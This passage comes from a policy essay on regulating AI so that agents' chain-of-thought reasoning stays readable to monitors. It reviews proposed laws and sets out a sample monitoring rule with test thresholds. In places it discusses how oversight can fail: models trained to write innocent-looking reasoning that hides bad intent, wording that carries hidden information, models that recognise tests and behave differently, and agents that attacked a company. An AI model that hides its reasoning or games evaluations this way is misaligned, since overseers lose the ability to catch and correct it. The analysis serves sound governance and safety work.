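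Several bills in Congress go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), comes closest to a design rule. It would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems but let them choose the method. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

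Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their definition includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The ban would therefore apply to a capability, regardless of the design that produces it.

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, can veto them.

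### Banning a design feature

A government could ban models that do too much reasoning without writing it down. The best argument for a ban is that developers may want to keep reasoning readable but fear that their competitors will not. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this a coordination problem. A ban would assure each company that its rivals faced the same limit.

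The line would be hard to draw, because every neural network does some of its work internally. A ban on loops would prohibit Ouro but allow an ordinary network with 192 layers, which takes just as many steps in a row. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies report a measure that applies equally to both designs. It is called opaque serial depth, and is roughly the largest number of successive steps a model can take without producing readable text.

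Even this measures only how much a model could hide. For example, doubling Ouro's loops made it clearly harder to monitor on only some of the tasks Wang and colleagues tested. A limit on depth could therefore exclude some models that are easy to oversee.

A ban could also block safer methods of training. Korbak and colleagues think developers could plausibly improve a model's behaviour a good deal by rewarding particular kinds of reasoning, though this might make the chain of thought less revealing. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. They also suggest that a company deploying an architecture without readable reasoning should document why it did so.

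### Requiring a result

A performance standard would let developers choose the architecture but require evidence that people can oversee the model. That evidence could be a minimum score in a monitoring test or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers who base a safety case on readable reasoning would also need to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. If the model could plan a serious cyberattack without writing anything, an innocent-looking chain of thought would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

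The main objection is that nobody knows what score is good enough, and companies do not yet measure the same things. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, including how legible a model's reasoning is and how much that reasoning helps a monitor. When they checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, they found that each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies were also hard to compare because their tests differed.

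Developers themselves support better tests. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for standard evaluations and for companies to publish the results where appropriate. But publication alone may not change much. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and released it despite much criticism. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

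### Subsidies, purchasing and public research

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel says he would rather reward AI companies for safety than punish them for its absence. He proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on a 1983 American law that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar push. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team only 1 or 2 per cent.

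He also suggests a credit of perhaps 10 per cent for customers who use certified AI services, and priority in government purchasing for companies with good safety records. The customer credit could also influence foreign developers, because they would have to meet the American criteria for their customers to qualify. Those criteria could include readable reasoning.

These measures are politically easier than a ban, but the money could easily be wasted. Arbel acknowledges that models often score better on safety tests because they have become more capable, which makes safety research hard to distinguish from ordinary development. He doubts that companies would go to great lengths to disguise ordinary research for a modest credit, but relabelling a project takes little effort, and companies would also claim the credit for work they had already planned. A 10 per cent discount might sway customers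 choosing between two similarly priced services, but not if the one with hidden reasoning cost half as much.

A government could instead pay researchers to train matched pairs of models at several sizes, compare the designs, and publish the results. Companies have little reason to run such experiments, since they would pay to train a model they did not intend to sell. The results would help settle disputes such as whether architecture contributed to the changes in Astra.

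Results from small models may not hold for large ones, and such experiments could also show companies how to make hidden reasoning work better. But the cost would be limited, and a government that funded several designs would not have to predict which would work best.

### Preparing to act later

Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate. They want regulators to collect information from developers, employ more technical experts and arrange independent audits. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American equivalent.

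Winter and Bullock favor rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, because governments have predicted technology badly and rules tend to stay in place once people have adapted to them. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. For AI, Congress could require readable reasoning only once independent testers found that a leading model could plan a serious attack without it.

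Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that collecting information gives officials few powers to abuse. A bigger weakness is that preparation does not influence designs in the meantime. If every leading company adopted hidden reasoning while the agency was still hiring, the agency would understand the problem better but would find it much harder to correct.

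### Regulating companies instead of designs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI designs change too quickly to be a good basis for deciding whom to regulate. Their main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which performed better partly because they spent more time reasoning before answering. The smaller version beat many leading models at maths and programming, though the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

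Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the banks manage their risks badly, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A company can also create risks unrelated to any particular model, for instance by failing to protect its research from spies.

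They warn that a law triggered by dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it. A spending threshold avoids this problem but would miss a company that built a powerful model cheaply. The Chinese firm DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its R1 system.

This is a strong argument against using a technical feature to decide which companies a law covers, but a weaker one against all rules on design, because regulators still have to decide what those companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept some requirements for models as part of a wider set of duties.

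### A readable-reasoning rule

A government that wanted to keep AI agents' reasoning readable without banning any architecture could adopt the following rule, which combines several of these proposals. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Provision |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |
| Models covered | All their agents, including those used only inside the company |
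| Definition of readable | A person who knows the language can follow the reasoning unaided, and it reflects how the model reached its decision |
| Test | Independent testers give the model 1,000 tasks in which it misbehaves and 1,000 ordinary ones, and a monitor reads its reasoning and actions |
| Threshold | The monitor catches at least 90 per cent of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of the ordinary tasks |
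| Alternative | A company may rely on other evidence, such as decoded vectors, if the monitor does equally well with it |
| End date | Two years after the rule takes effect, unless the legislature renews it |

Testers could grade the legibility of a model's reasoning on the 0-to-4 scale that Davies and Bearman recommend, but they would also need to check whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. One way is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model may have reached the answer some other way. Testers can also reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then performs worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

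No one has shown that a 90 per cent threshold is safe, and Korbak and colleagues say it is still unclear how much monitorability any particular use requires. Because the test has a margin of error, the monitor would have to catch about 916 of the 1,000 cases for testers to be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate was at least 90 per cent. At 10 million tasks a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 100,000 mistaken flags a day, though a company could often have the model try again.

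The rule measures how well the monitor does with all the evidence, not how much the reasoning helps. Suppose a monitor catches 60 per cent of one model's misbehaviour from actions alone and 90 per cent when it can also read the reasoning. For another model, the figures are 88 and 93 per cent. The reasoning helps more with the first model, but the second is easier to oversee.

A simpler rule would require every new model to be at least as monitorable as its predecessor. Judging by OpenAI's published results, this rule would probably have blocked Astra. But OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour less than half as often in Astra as in the older model, so the rule might have kept a worse-behaved model in use. It would also reward companies for starting with a low monitorability score.

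A company close to the threshold would be tempted to game the rule by training its model to write innocent-looking reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The rule could ban such training, but inspectors would need to see training records to enforce the ban. Testers should also keep their tasks secret and replace them regularly.

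A company could pass the test with an excellent monitor and then use a cheaper one, or none. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running. The rule would therefore have to require companies to use the monitor they tested. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

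At first, most of the rule's cost would come from testing and giving outsiders access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, finds that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has offered the full text in one of its settings. Companies have good reason to keep the full text secret, because competitors can train their own models on it. The rule could therefore limit access to approved testers. The evaluation organisation METR has already examined companies' internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Details of architecture are more sensitive, and Anthropic has warned that they could easily leak.

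The rule would become a larger burden if hidden reasoning began to work well in the best models. Suppose a model takes 100 seconds to do a task and spends 80 of them reasoning in text. If reasoning in vectors were 2.5 times as fast, as it was for LOTUS, the whole task would take 52 seconds, so keeping the reasoning in text would nearly double the time. Under the rule's alternative test, a company could use the faster method if it also made the vectors readable enough for a monitor.

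Limiting the rule to two years would discourage investment in AI less than a similar limit would for a power station, because developers replace their models so often. The legislature could also end the rule early if, for two generations of models in a row, monitors that saw only actions did as well as those that read the reasoning. Davies and Bearman agree that preserving the chain of thought would then matter less.

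**If other countries decline.** Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States could cover much of the industry on its own. The European Union could apply the rule to models sold in Europe, but not to agents that an American company used only in its own laboratories. Neither could easily stop people from downloading a foreign model and running it themselves.

If foreign agents were twice as fast, companies covered by the rule would lose customers and press for its repeal. The rule would still make those companies' agents easier to catch, which has some value even if no other country adopts it, but it would do nothing about a dangerous agent built elsewhere. A government acting alone might therefore limit the rule to agents with access to sensitive systems, such as power grids, where safety matters more than speed.

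### Is it too early?

AI changes faster than legislatures normally work. Davies and Bearman's report first circulated in July 2026, and by November three sections needed substantial changes, largely because of Astra. If a legislature took two years to write a technical rule, the rule would apply to models that did not exist when drafting began. Regulators can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a law, which is one reason to leave the technical details to regulators.

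Frequent replacement also weakens lock-in. A business that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, though it must check that its software still works. Looped models and ordinary ones run on the same chips and use much of the same software, so existing equipment gives neither a large advantage. Sparse networks are at a greater disadvantage, because today's AI chips are built for dense arithmetic and gain little from connections scattered irregularly through a network.

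The blind giant's quandary is less severe for readable reasoning than it was for television, because the government still has influence while it is learning. Davies and Bearman write that no leading model is confirmed to reason entirely in vectors. A rule preserving written reasoning would therefore require few changes now. That could change quickly if a company found a much faster method, because its rivals could copy it without replacing their chips. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* calls a move to vector reasoning probably the most worrying threat to monitoring, but warns that most policies to prevent it involve complex trade-offs.

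Requiring a Scientist AI or a system with formal guarantees for general use is much harder to justify. Nobody has built a version of either that could replace today's general assistants, so a mandate would in effect ban those assistants until somebody did. Regulators would learn more from research funding and narrow trials, with much less disruption.

The political timing depends partly on the American states. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Fiefia also objects to a proposed three-year federal limit on state AI laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

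Technology companies want a single national standard, and their trade group CCIA says different state rules would be especially expensive for small firms. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure relies on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

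The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write it, proposed allowing stricter state laws. States could then try different monitoring tests before Congress chose one, though developers would have to comply with all of them until then.
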